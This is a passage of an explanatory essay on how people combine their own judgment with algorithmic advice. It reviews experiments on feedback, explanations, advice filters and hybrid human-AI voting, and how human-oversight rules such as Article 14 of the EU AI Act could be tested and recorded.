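Recommendations may also shield lenient judges. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright finds this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision. In both studies, judges may have changed how closely they followed the algorithm without changing their minds about who was more accurate, but neither result proves this.

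### What experience changes

Experience can improve people's own judgment without improving their use of an algorithm. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters who reported considerable experience were right 73% of the time without AI, compared with 70% for the others. With the nearly perfect AI, however, the experienced recruiters were right 84% of the time and the others 87%. These differences are small enough to be chance, but their direction is consistent with experience making people readier to trust their own judgment, even when they have been told that the AI is almost never wrong. Similarly, the national security professionals gave advice little weight, and the baseball fans made less use of a helpful rule.

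Among the judges, experience made no reliable difference, perhaps because they seldom find out which of their overrides were mistakes.

Information that the algorithm lacks explains more of the cases in which professionals add something. Clinical histories made radiologists more accurate, and the better judges apparently got their advantage from details that the algorithm ignores. But all the judges had those details and most still did worse than the algorithm, so extra information helps only those who can tell which parts of it matter.

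This advantage may also be temporary. The algorithm could use the clinical history too if hospitals solved the privacy and technical problems of supplying it, and Angelova and colleagues suggest that the risk score include the facts the best judges rely on. Information that a student gives an adviser in confidence is harder to add to an algorithm.

None of this settles whether experts know more than other people about how they compare with an algorithm. In a closing questionnaire, Dell'Acqua asked recruiters whether they could improve on the AI's scores, which is close to asking how they compare with it, but his paper doesn't report their answers.

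## Which changes help people compare and act

On average, people working with an AI do better than they would alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The combination beat the human alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same for generative AI. In the 171 effects for which they knew how the AI did alone, the combination fell short by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents found and read the papers for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

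The 2024 result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination outperformed people by 0.46 standard deviations where they were the better of the two, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the algorithm. They cite two tasks that researchers had tested with the same design. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%.

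But the pattern can also arise when people choose equally well in both situations. Suppose a person takes the AI's answer in 40% of the disagreements where it is right and in 10% of those where it is wrong. If she is right in 80% of cases and the AI in 70%, with independent errors, she will be right in 83% with its help. If the accuracies are swapped, she will be right in 78%, which is less than the AI's 80%. Mostly keeping her own answer hurts her accuracy far more when the AI is better. She could gain from finding out who is better, from help in acting on that knowledge, or from a procedure that doesn't require her to choose.

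### Outcome feedback and explanations

Many researchers have hoped that explaining an algorithm's predictions would help people use it better. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations with outcome feedback in two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants. People estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date. They first judged every couple without help, then saw an AI's predictions and could revise their own. Some also saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. About half the participants learned the real outcome after each revision.

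Feedback raised the weight participants gave to the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations raised it by at most about half as much, and not reliably. The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so relying on it more should have helped. In the first experiment, feedback reduced people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations. In the second, the reduction was about 0.05 and could be due to chance. Explanations made no reliable difference to accuracy in either experiment.

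Feedback doesn't seem to have taught people when to follow the AI. Among those who saw no explanations, the AI's predictions reduced the average error by 14.6% without feedback and by 18.5% with it. But people made their prediction worse in 21% of cases without feedback and in 23% with it, and by a larger amount when they had feedback. Those with feedback apparently followed the AI more closely whether or not it helped. With only ten couples that counted, they could hardly have learned much more. The AI also predicted better than people throughout, so the experiments can't show whether feedback would have led people to stop following a worse one, as it did for the students whose chatbot had always been wrong.

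Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* that combinations of humans and AI look disappointing because most experiments give people no chance to learn from feedback. They re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis, noting which ones had shown participants the correct answers. They released the re-analysis in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. The table gives their estimates, in standard deviations, of how far the combination outperformed the better of the two working alone.

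| Conditions | Effects | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Both estimates with feedback are positive, but neither is clearly above zero. The estimated difference between conditions with and without feedback is 0.34, but the true difference could also be zero. The contrast is stronger where people had explanations, and Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can check them against outcomes.

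Only 10 of the 74 papers gave participants feedback, and one of them, an image-classification study by Tejeda and colleagues (2022), supplied 48 effects. The supplement's list of feedback studies contains 11 papers and 137 effects, so the count is uncertain. More importantly, none of these studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the comparison is between experiments that also had different tasks, people and algorithms. More than half of the listed papers used pictures, such as leaves or baggage X-rays, where people can often see which cases are hard. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each factor from the original meta-analysis in turn, and the direction of the result stayed the same. That can't rule out the combined effect of several factors, or the effect of factors that nobody recorded.

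Ahn and colleagues assigned both feedback and explanations at random and found no sign that either made the other more useful. This is better evidence on that point than the re-analysis, though it comes from one task with very few cases. Averages over a whole experiment may also miss learning that appears only towards the end, and only three of the feedback studies followed people from case to case.

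Feedback is easy to provide when outcomes arrive quickly. It can still do harm when each outcome is mostly luck, as it did for the people predicting rearrests, whose estimates drifted towards 0% and 100%.

### Checking a random sample of the unseen cases

Feedback doesn't help when nobody learns the outcome. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a doctor learns the true diagnosis only for patients she biopsies, so she can wrongly conclude that a good machine is bad. She could correct this by also checking a random sample of the patients she would otherwise send home.

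Take the earlier machine that judges 90 of every 100 patients correctly, but only 18 of the 26 whom it sends for a biopsy. It clears the other 74, 72 of them correctly. Now suppose that a lottery sends one in ten of those 74 for a biopsy as well. On average it picks 7.4 patients, and the machine was right about 7.2 of them. Each one stands for ten, so she counts each result ten times:

estimated accuracy = (18 + 10 × 7.2) / 100 = 90%

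This removes the verification bias, because every kind of case now counts as often as it occurs. Without the weights, most of the bias would remain. If she added the checks to her other results unweighted, the machine would have been right about 25.2 of 33.4 patients, or 75%, which is closer to the 70% machine's accuracy than to the 90% machine's. In the model, a doctor who always follows the machine and doesn't weight the checks would have to check more than a quarter of the cleared patients to keep her belief in it from falling. With the weights, her belief changes on average as it would if she saw every outcome.

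She has to pick the patients at random. If she picks the ones who worry her, the sample will be distorted again. She also has to write down her own opinion of each patient before she sees the machine's, so that she can score both opinions on the same cases.

Among 1,000 patients, the lottery would add about 74 biopsies, of which about two would find cancer. She would then know the machine's accuracy on those patients to within roughly three percentage points. A clinic might use a follow-up examination instead of a biopsy. A lender could do this more easily, by approving a random few of the applicants it would normally reject and accepting some defaults. In the bail study, the shift system partly served the same purpose by accident, because defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed sometimes came before a lenient one.

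The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that people would use the results well. An organisation would do better to calculate the weighted scores itself than to give its staff many extra outcomes.

### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Even a clear comparison may not change what people do. The students in Liang and colleagues' study asked for help on only about half of the hard items, even when they saw the algorithm's score beside their own.

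Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, used a filter to control when people saw advice. They built it from 6,250 earlier predictions of whether defendants would break the terms of their release, each marked with whether the person or a risk assessment had come closer. In the experiment, 1,096 people each made a first prediction for 50 defendants. The filter used that prediction, the risk assessment and the description of the defendant to estimate whether the assessment was likely to be closer than the person. People saw the assessment only if it was, and could then revise their prediction. Other groups saw it always, never or at random, and one group saw it exactly when it was actually closer, which no real system could arrange. Scores are 1 minus the squared error.

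| When people saw the assessment | Score | Adopted it exactly, when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the filter expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| When it was in fact closer | 0.825 | 72% |

The filter was right about whether to show the assessment in 74% of cases, and showed it in 37%. People who had the filter did better than people who always saw the assessment. They would have scored higher, about 0.80, by copying the assessment every time, although they slightly outdid the assessment when Noti and Chen measured plain error instead of squared error.

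People were also more likely to follow advice when they saw it less often. They followed randomly timed advice almost as often as advice the filter showed when their first prediction was probably poor, so the filter's choice of cases can't be the main reason. Noti and Chen suggest that people get used to constant advice and stop paying attention to it.

The filter also changed which mistakes people made. If a prediction above 30% counts as high risk, people with the filter wrongly flagged 23% of the defendants who kept to the terms, compared with 38% for people who always saw the assessment. But people with the filter missed 51% of the defendants who broke the terms, compared with 42%. Per 100 defendants, that is about 10 fewer false alarms and 3 more misses, and some courts would think the added misses outweigh the avoided false alarms.

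A filter like this can only be trained on cases with known outcomes. Noti and Chen used data on defendants whom courts had released, so their data can't show whether the filter would work for people judges normally jail. The filter would first need something like random checks.

A simpler approach is to hold the advice back until people ask for it or have given their own answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, where people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. In one experiment, 80 people saw its answer immediately for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest, which they did 27% of the time. Having to ask made them less accurate when the AI was right and perhaps more accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't change reliably.

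In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The table compares this with showing the AI's answer immediately, and gives the results as shares of all decisions.

| Kind of mistake | AI's answer shown at once | Shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct AI answer | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong AI answer after seeing it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
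| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its answer | – | 1.9% |
| Total | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that holding advice back makes people rely less on wrong advice, but also less on right advice. That fits the experiment in which people had to ask for the advice. But in the experiment where people answered before seeing it, they rejected correct advice less often and also accepted wrong advice less often. By the published figures, they switched to the AI's answer in about 59% of disagreements when it was right and 16% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. When they made the AI's mistake on their own, however, they saw no disagreement and had no reason to reconsider. Counting those cases, they ended up with the AI's wrong answer more often than people who saw it at once (2.8% against 2.1%). The small difference in total mistakes could be chance.

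Training could teach people to give an algorithm the same weight every time. The strawberry planner would learn to start from the model's forecast and change it only for information the model lacks, such as the promotion. She wouldn't need to know whether she or the model is more accurate, but she would need to know what information the model uses and estimate how much the missing information should change the forecast. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm even though they had facts it didn't use, so telling people to use such facts wouldn't be enough. Practice would have to show them which facts justify an adjustment and how large it should be. Teaching people only to judge their own skill is a weaker remedy, since the tutorial on logic questions didn't clearly improve anyone's decisions.

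### Letting the human and the AI judge separately

All these remedies still leave one person to decide whether to believe the algorithm. An organisation can avoid that by giving the human and the AI different parts of a task. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the work this way had better results than those that didn't, measured against whichever of the human or AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because the experiments may have differed in other ways. Many decisions, such as whether a mole is cancerous, also have no obvious parts to divide.

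Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examine a procedure for such cases called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also doesn't see the AI's answer, decides. The outcome is the same as a majority vote among the two people and the AI, but the second person judges only the cases where their vote could change the result.

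If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and all errors are independent, the accuracy of the tree is

h·a + h·(1 − a)·h + (1 − h)·a·h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person agrees with whichever is right. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the tree is right about 83% of the time, more often than either person or the AI alone. If each person is right only 60% of the time, the tree is right about 74% of the time, less often than the AI alone. For the tree to beat an AI that is right 80% of the time, each person must be right more than two thirds of the time.

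The researchers applied the procedure to ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. They took the answers people had given without AI, worked out what every possible pair of people would have decided using the tree, and compared those decisions with the ones made by people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 overall. In four of them, the difference could be due to chance.

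They also made 16 comparisons with people who had seen explanations or other extra information from the AI. The tree was better in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time, so the second person's answer was little better than chance.

The advantage comes from how the two procedures settle disagreements. The table gives averages across the ten datasets.

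| When the AI disagreed with the first person, it was | Share of all cases | Advised person ended up right | Second person was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

The second person is much worse than an advised person at rejecting the AI's mistakes, since she tends to make the same mistakes herself. But she has no earlier answer to defend, so she sides with the AI far more often when it is right. Out of 34 disagreements in every 100 cases, an advised person gets about 18 right and the tree about 21. Always siding with the AI would also get 21 right. On these averages, the tree recovers the correct answers people lose by sticking with their own, without clearly improving on the AI. At the same rates, the tree would lose its advantage over advice if the AI were right in fewer than about 47% of disagreements.

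The tree adds human work, since it needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and in about a third on average. That comes to seven or eight extra judgments for each additional correct decision. Berger and colleagues suggest keeping senior experts for the second role, where they would see only the disputed cases. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, people paired with a strong second judge did 6 to 17 percentage points better than with AI advice, while those paired with a weak one did 1 to 3 points worse.

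Nobody in these datasets worked under the tree's rules. A doctor might take less care if she knew that an AI, and perhaps a colleague, would judge the same patient. The second doctor would know that the case had caused a disagreement, which could make her more careful or simply more inclined to order a biopsy.

People using the procedure don't have to estimate the AI's accuracy or their own; they only need to be good at the task. But someone still has to decide that the AI should get one vote in three. That was far too little for the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, and the formula puts the tree's accuracy at only about 69%. An organisation is better placed than any of its staff to judge how much weight the AI should get, because it can pool thousands of cases. The tree also produces the records the organisation needs, since everyone answers before seeing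 the AI's advice.

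## What this means for human oversight

Many laws allow an organisation to use an algorithm for serious decisions only if a person oversees it. These laws assume that the overseer can tell when the algorithm is wrong and will then overrule it. They also assume, usually implicitly, that she will accept its correct recommendations. She has to pick the right cases to overrule, though she doesn't have to be more accurate than the algorithm overall.

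### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

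The people who oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stop it safely. They must be able to keep in mind that people may rely on its output automatically or too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

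Article 14 warns against relying too much on an algorithm but not against rejecting its good advice. An overseer who takes the warning seriously may override the algorithm more often, whether or not she is right. Awareness of the risk may not prevent over-reliance either, since people in some studies kept deferring to automated systems after being trained and explicitly told to check them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems, and so doesn't adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. For example, an employer can make an overseer over-rely on any system by giving her two minutes per case.

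The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, an amendment published on 24 July, postponed it (European Union, 2026). Under the text from the Council of the European Union, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities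 must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit-scoring model for years without meeting Article 14.

### When overrides help

Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, and 900 are right. A reviewer reverses 80 of the 1,000, correcting 30 mistakes but introducing 50 new ones. That leaves 880 correct decisions, so her changes lower accuracy from 90% to 88%.

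When there are only two possible answers, every reversal either corrects a mistake or creates one. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of the reversed recommendations were wrong. In general,

change in accuracy = share of cases reversed × (2 × share of reversals that were justified − 1)

which here is 0.08 × (2 × 0.375 − 1) = −0.02.

The reviewer has some ability to spot mistakes, since she reverses 30% of the wrong recommendations and only about 6% of the correct ones. But there are nine times as many correct recommendations, so her reversals would improve accuracy only if she were more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a correct one. The table shows the results if she reverses the same percentages of wrong and correct recommendations from other algorithms.

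| Algorithm right | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 cases | Mistakes added | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 39 | 75.1% |
| 80% | 60 | 44 | 81.6% |
| 90% | 30 | 50 | 88.0% |
| 95% | 15 | 53 | 91.2% |

The reviewer's overrides stop helping once the algorithm is right more than about 84% of the time. Replacing a mediocre algorithm with a good one can therefore make her review harmful, even if she works the same way. Her manager might not notice, because the final decisions are still more accurate than before.

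Whether oversight works depends on which of the algorithm's decisions the reviewer reverses, so the average accuracy of the reviewer and the algorithm isn't enough to judge it. Suppose the reviewer is right 80% of the time without help, the algorithm is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 260 of 1,000 cases, and she will be right in 80 of those. If she reverses all 260, accuracy falls to 80%. If she reverses a random 80 of them, it falls to about 87%. If she reverses only 40 and is right about 30, it rises to 92%. If she could pick out exactly the 80 where she is right, it would reach 98%.

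These sums count all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose all 80 of the original reversals sent a patient for further tests, and 30 of those patients turned out to be ill and 50 healthy. The reviewer has lowered accuracy, but her overrides are still worthwhile if missing an illness is more than 5/3 times as bad as testing a healthy person. An institution should settle that ratio before it looks at the results, because afterwards it could choose one that justifies almost any record of overrides.

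### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that human oversight policies make faulty algorithms look safe without reliably protecting anyone. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can avoid this restriction by having someone approve each decision. Fourteen stressed that people must keep their discretion. Seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defined this precisely.

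Green's first objection is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. Police in London, for example, judged a live face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and some studies found that they treated black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. Green also points out that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. He thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one, which seems right for bail decisions, where nothing in the file shows whether the prediction is correct. It isn't always true, since the quiz experts could recognise a correct answer they hadn't thought of.

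His second objection concerns legitimacy and blame. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that he would have received the same sentence without the score. Green replies that a score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that can't change any.

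In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man because of a false face recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. More careful officers could have prevented the arrest, but Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system. He argues that oversight rules would shift blame onto front-line staff in this way even if the staff were good at catching mistakes.

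The evidence for his first objection is strongest when the algorithm is better than the people overseeing it. In the 2024 meta-analysis, adding people to a stronger AI lowered performance on average, while adding an AI to stronger people raised it. Human review may therefore work best against weak algorithms, where people most need protection. But it isn't reliable even then, since the Osaka students followed a forecaster that was clearly worse than they were.

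The EU has partly closed the loophole for agencies that add a person merely to escape regulation. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't stop a system from counting as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. Such a system must have human oversight and also meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and data. These rules don't answer the objection that officials may trust a system too much because somebody is watching it.

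### What people can add

Oversight can be worth having even if it doesn't improve average accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit or is turned down for a job may reasonably want a person to explain the decision and take responsibility for it. This works only if that person had enough time, information and authority to decide differently; otherwise, holding them accountable just protects whoever set up the system.

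Appeals are a more promising use of human review, because people are more likely to appeal when the decision is wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, suppose that half of the 100 people with wrong decisions appeal, and a tenth of the 900 with correct ones. A reviewer then sees 50 wrong decisions and 90 correct ones. If she reverses the same percentage of each as before, she corrects 15 mistakes and adds 5, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, whereas reviewing every case lowered it to 88%.

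Green's objection to appeals is that they put the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know how to appeal or can't afford to. People are also unlikely to appeal against a mistake in their own favour, so a lender would still need another way to find the bad loans it approved.

People can also weigh values that the algorithm leaves out. A judge may accept that a father has a high risk of reoffending but give him a shorter sentence because his children depend on him. If he does reoffend, a simple count of overrides would include her decision as a mistake, even though she agreed with the prediction. Green agrees that government decisions often need this kind of discretion. But he cites experiments in which seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A person who makes the final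 decision may therefore still weigh her values differently than she would have without the algorithm.

Unusual cases are another reason to keep people involved. If a clerk types an extra zero into a benefit applicant's income, the algorithm may reject the application, but a reviewer who has seen the payslip can correct the mistake. Green mentions a 2020 evaluation of a child welfare risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Some of the bail judges probably improved on their algorithm too. These examples show that oversight can work, but an agency can't assume that its own staff will do as well.

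*Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, argues against removing people altogether because that would limit performance to whatever the AI can achieve alone. It also suggests that people make an AI's decisions worse partly because they want to contribute something, especially when they are legally responsible for the result. If so, a law that makes someone responsible for overseeing a good algorithm could cause harmful overrides.

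### Testing overseers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways an institution can check its oversight, which are going through a list of requirements and testing what overseers do. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has been told about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. It takes few resources to use, but the overseer could still miss most of the algorithm's mistakes even if every item is met. A test would measure whether the overseer notices wrong outputs and overrides them correctly while monitoring the system for a set time.

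Tests cost more than checklists, need people who can design experiments, and may have to be repeated whenever the system or the staff change. For some requirements, such as fairness, there may be no agreed right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running a test when a checklist gives no clear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

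*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them. One of these is to assess whether operators can supervise a system and intervene when necessary. The arithmetic above shows why an assessor would also need to check whether operators intervene in the right cases.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has published more detailed guidance in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment tool for those institutions. The checklist suggests that they periodically test how staff decide without the system, record and analyse every override, and have an independent third party audit the system and its operators. It also suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, including both positive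 and negative decisions, and, where it is safe, planting errors to see how accurately and quickly operators respond.

Planted errors are useful for testing reviewers because the tester knows the right answer, though they may be easier to spot than real ones. An institution also has to count how often reviewers reverse correct recommendations. Suppose an algorithm is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer catches 90% of its mistakes but reverses 10% of its correct recommendations. She corrects 45 mistakes and adds 95, so accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, even though she would do very well on a test that counted only the errors she caught.

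How often people override an algorithm is a poor measure of oversight on its own. Under some official guidance that Green cites, decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The EDPS, by contrast, treats a frequent need for intervention as a sign that the system is badly designed and unfit for use. Both concerns are reasonable, but the override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right.

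Override targets meant to prove that reviewers aren't rubber stamps could make decisions less accurate. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 recommendations and 90% are correct. Without a target, a reviewer would reverse 30, all of them wrong, and raise accuracy to 93%. If she reverses another 50 at random to meet a target, only about four of those will have been wrong, and accuracy will fall to about 89%.

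### What an institution has to record

The original example shows which records are necessary. The reviewer's 1,000 decisions fall into four groups.

| | Recommendation was right | Recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepted it | 850 | 70 |
| Reviewer reversed it | 50 | 30 |

If the institution logs only recommendations and final decisions, it knows that the reviewer accepted 920 recommendations and reversed 80. To learn whether the reversals helped, it needs the outcomes of those 80 cases. To estimate how many mistakes she missed, it also needs outcomes for a random sample of the 920.

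Suppose it checks all 80 reversals and a random tenth of the accepted recommendations. On average, it will find that about 85 of those 92 accepted recommendations were right. Counting each of them ten times, it can estimate from only 172 outcomes that the algorithm alone would have been right in 50 + 850 = 900 cases, and that the reviewer was right in 30 + 850 = 880. The estimate of missed mistakes is much rougher, because a sample of 92 only narrows their number to between about 20 and 120.

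Sometimes the decision itself prevents the institution from observing the outcome. It can't see what a jailed defendant would have done if released, for example, and may have to estimate this from the cases of more lenient judges, as the bail study did. For a medical scan, it could ask several specialists to judge the case without telling them what the reviewer or the algorithm decided.

The institution also needs the reviewer's first judgments, made before she sees the recommendation. Suppose that in 25 of the 70 cases where she accepted a wrong recommendation, she had the right answer at first and gave way to the algorithm. In the other 45 she made the same mistake herself, so encouraging her to trust her own judgment wouldn't help, though a second person or better information might. The institution can also use first judgments to measure how accurate she is without help and to work out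 how other procedures, such as the hybrid confirmation tree, would have performed. Collecting them takes time, but a random subset of cases would be enough for most of these purposes.

The reasons for overrides are also worth recording. Suppose that in 20 of the 80 reversals the reviewer cited a document the algorithm hadn't used, and the algorithm's recommendation was wrong in 16. In the other 60 she cited only her general impression, and the recommendation was wrong in 14. If she had made only the 20 reversals based on a document, accuracy would have risen from 90% to 91.2%.

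### Who should decide how far to rely on the algorithm

The organisation should set the normal level of reliance from pooled data, and the individual should decide when a case calls for an exception. Most people can't judge the normal level from their own experience. If 37.5% of a reviewer's reversals are justified, she needs about 123 of them to show that the share is below half, by the standard used for the planner. At 80 reversals per 1,000 cases, that takes about 1,540 cases, or about three years for a reviewer who decides 500 a year, even if she learns every outcome. Twenty such reviewers could pool enough data in about two months.

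Pooled data can also show where review is useful. In-Mind describes systems that decide confident cases themselves and send uncertain ones to a person. Suppose the 300 least certain cases contain 80 of the algorithm's 100 mistakes. If the reviewer sees only those cases and reverses the same percentages as before, she corrects 24 mistakes and introduces about 12 new ones, so accuracy rises to about 91%. But she may find these cases harder than most, so the organisation would have to check that she still does as well on them.

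An individual overseer has the advantage of seeing the current case. Pooled data describe past cases, so she can't use them to decide what to do about a mistyped income or a phone call that the algorithm has no record of. They may also be out of date if the system has just changed. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises the authority's guidance as requiring human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those outside the algorithm's inputs. Overseers have most to offer on those outside factors, although the bail judges' record shows that extra facts can also mislead.

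An agency that has paid for an algorithm may not want to find out that it works badly, and a company may prefer whatever needs the fewest staff. Green therefore proposes that a government agency must justify its use of an algorithm in a written report, with evidence that any human oversight works. The agency would test this oversight in a laboratory, first with lay people and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could start using the algorithm, and the agency would have to keep monitoring its staff's decisions afterwards.

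Outside regulators can also act on problems that no case worker could fix. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes regulators who follow formal procedures, record their reasons, and can order retraining or restrict or withdraw a system's approval. If a system is wrong too often, withdrawing it protects more people than asking each overseer to catch its mistakes.

Once Article 14 applies, an organisation that uses a high-risk system won't be able to hold overseers to its normal level of reliance, because they must be able to disregard the output in any particular situation. It could still tell them how past overrides turned out and ask for a written reason for each new one. Writing a reason takes effort, so the requirement may discourage justified overrides as well as harmful ones. The organisation could test this by requiring reasons from a random half of its overseers and comparing the two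 groups' outcomes.
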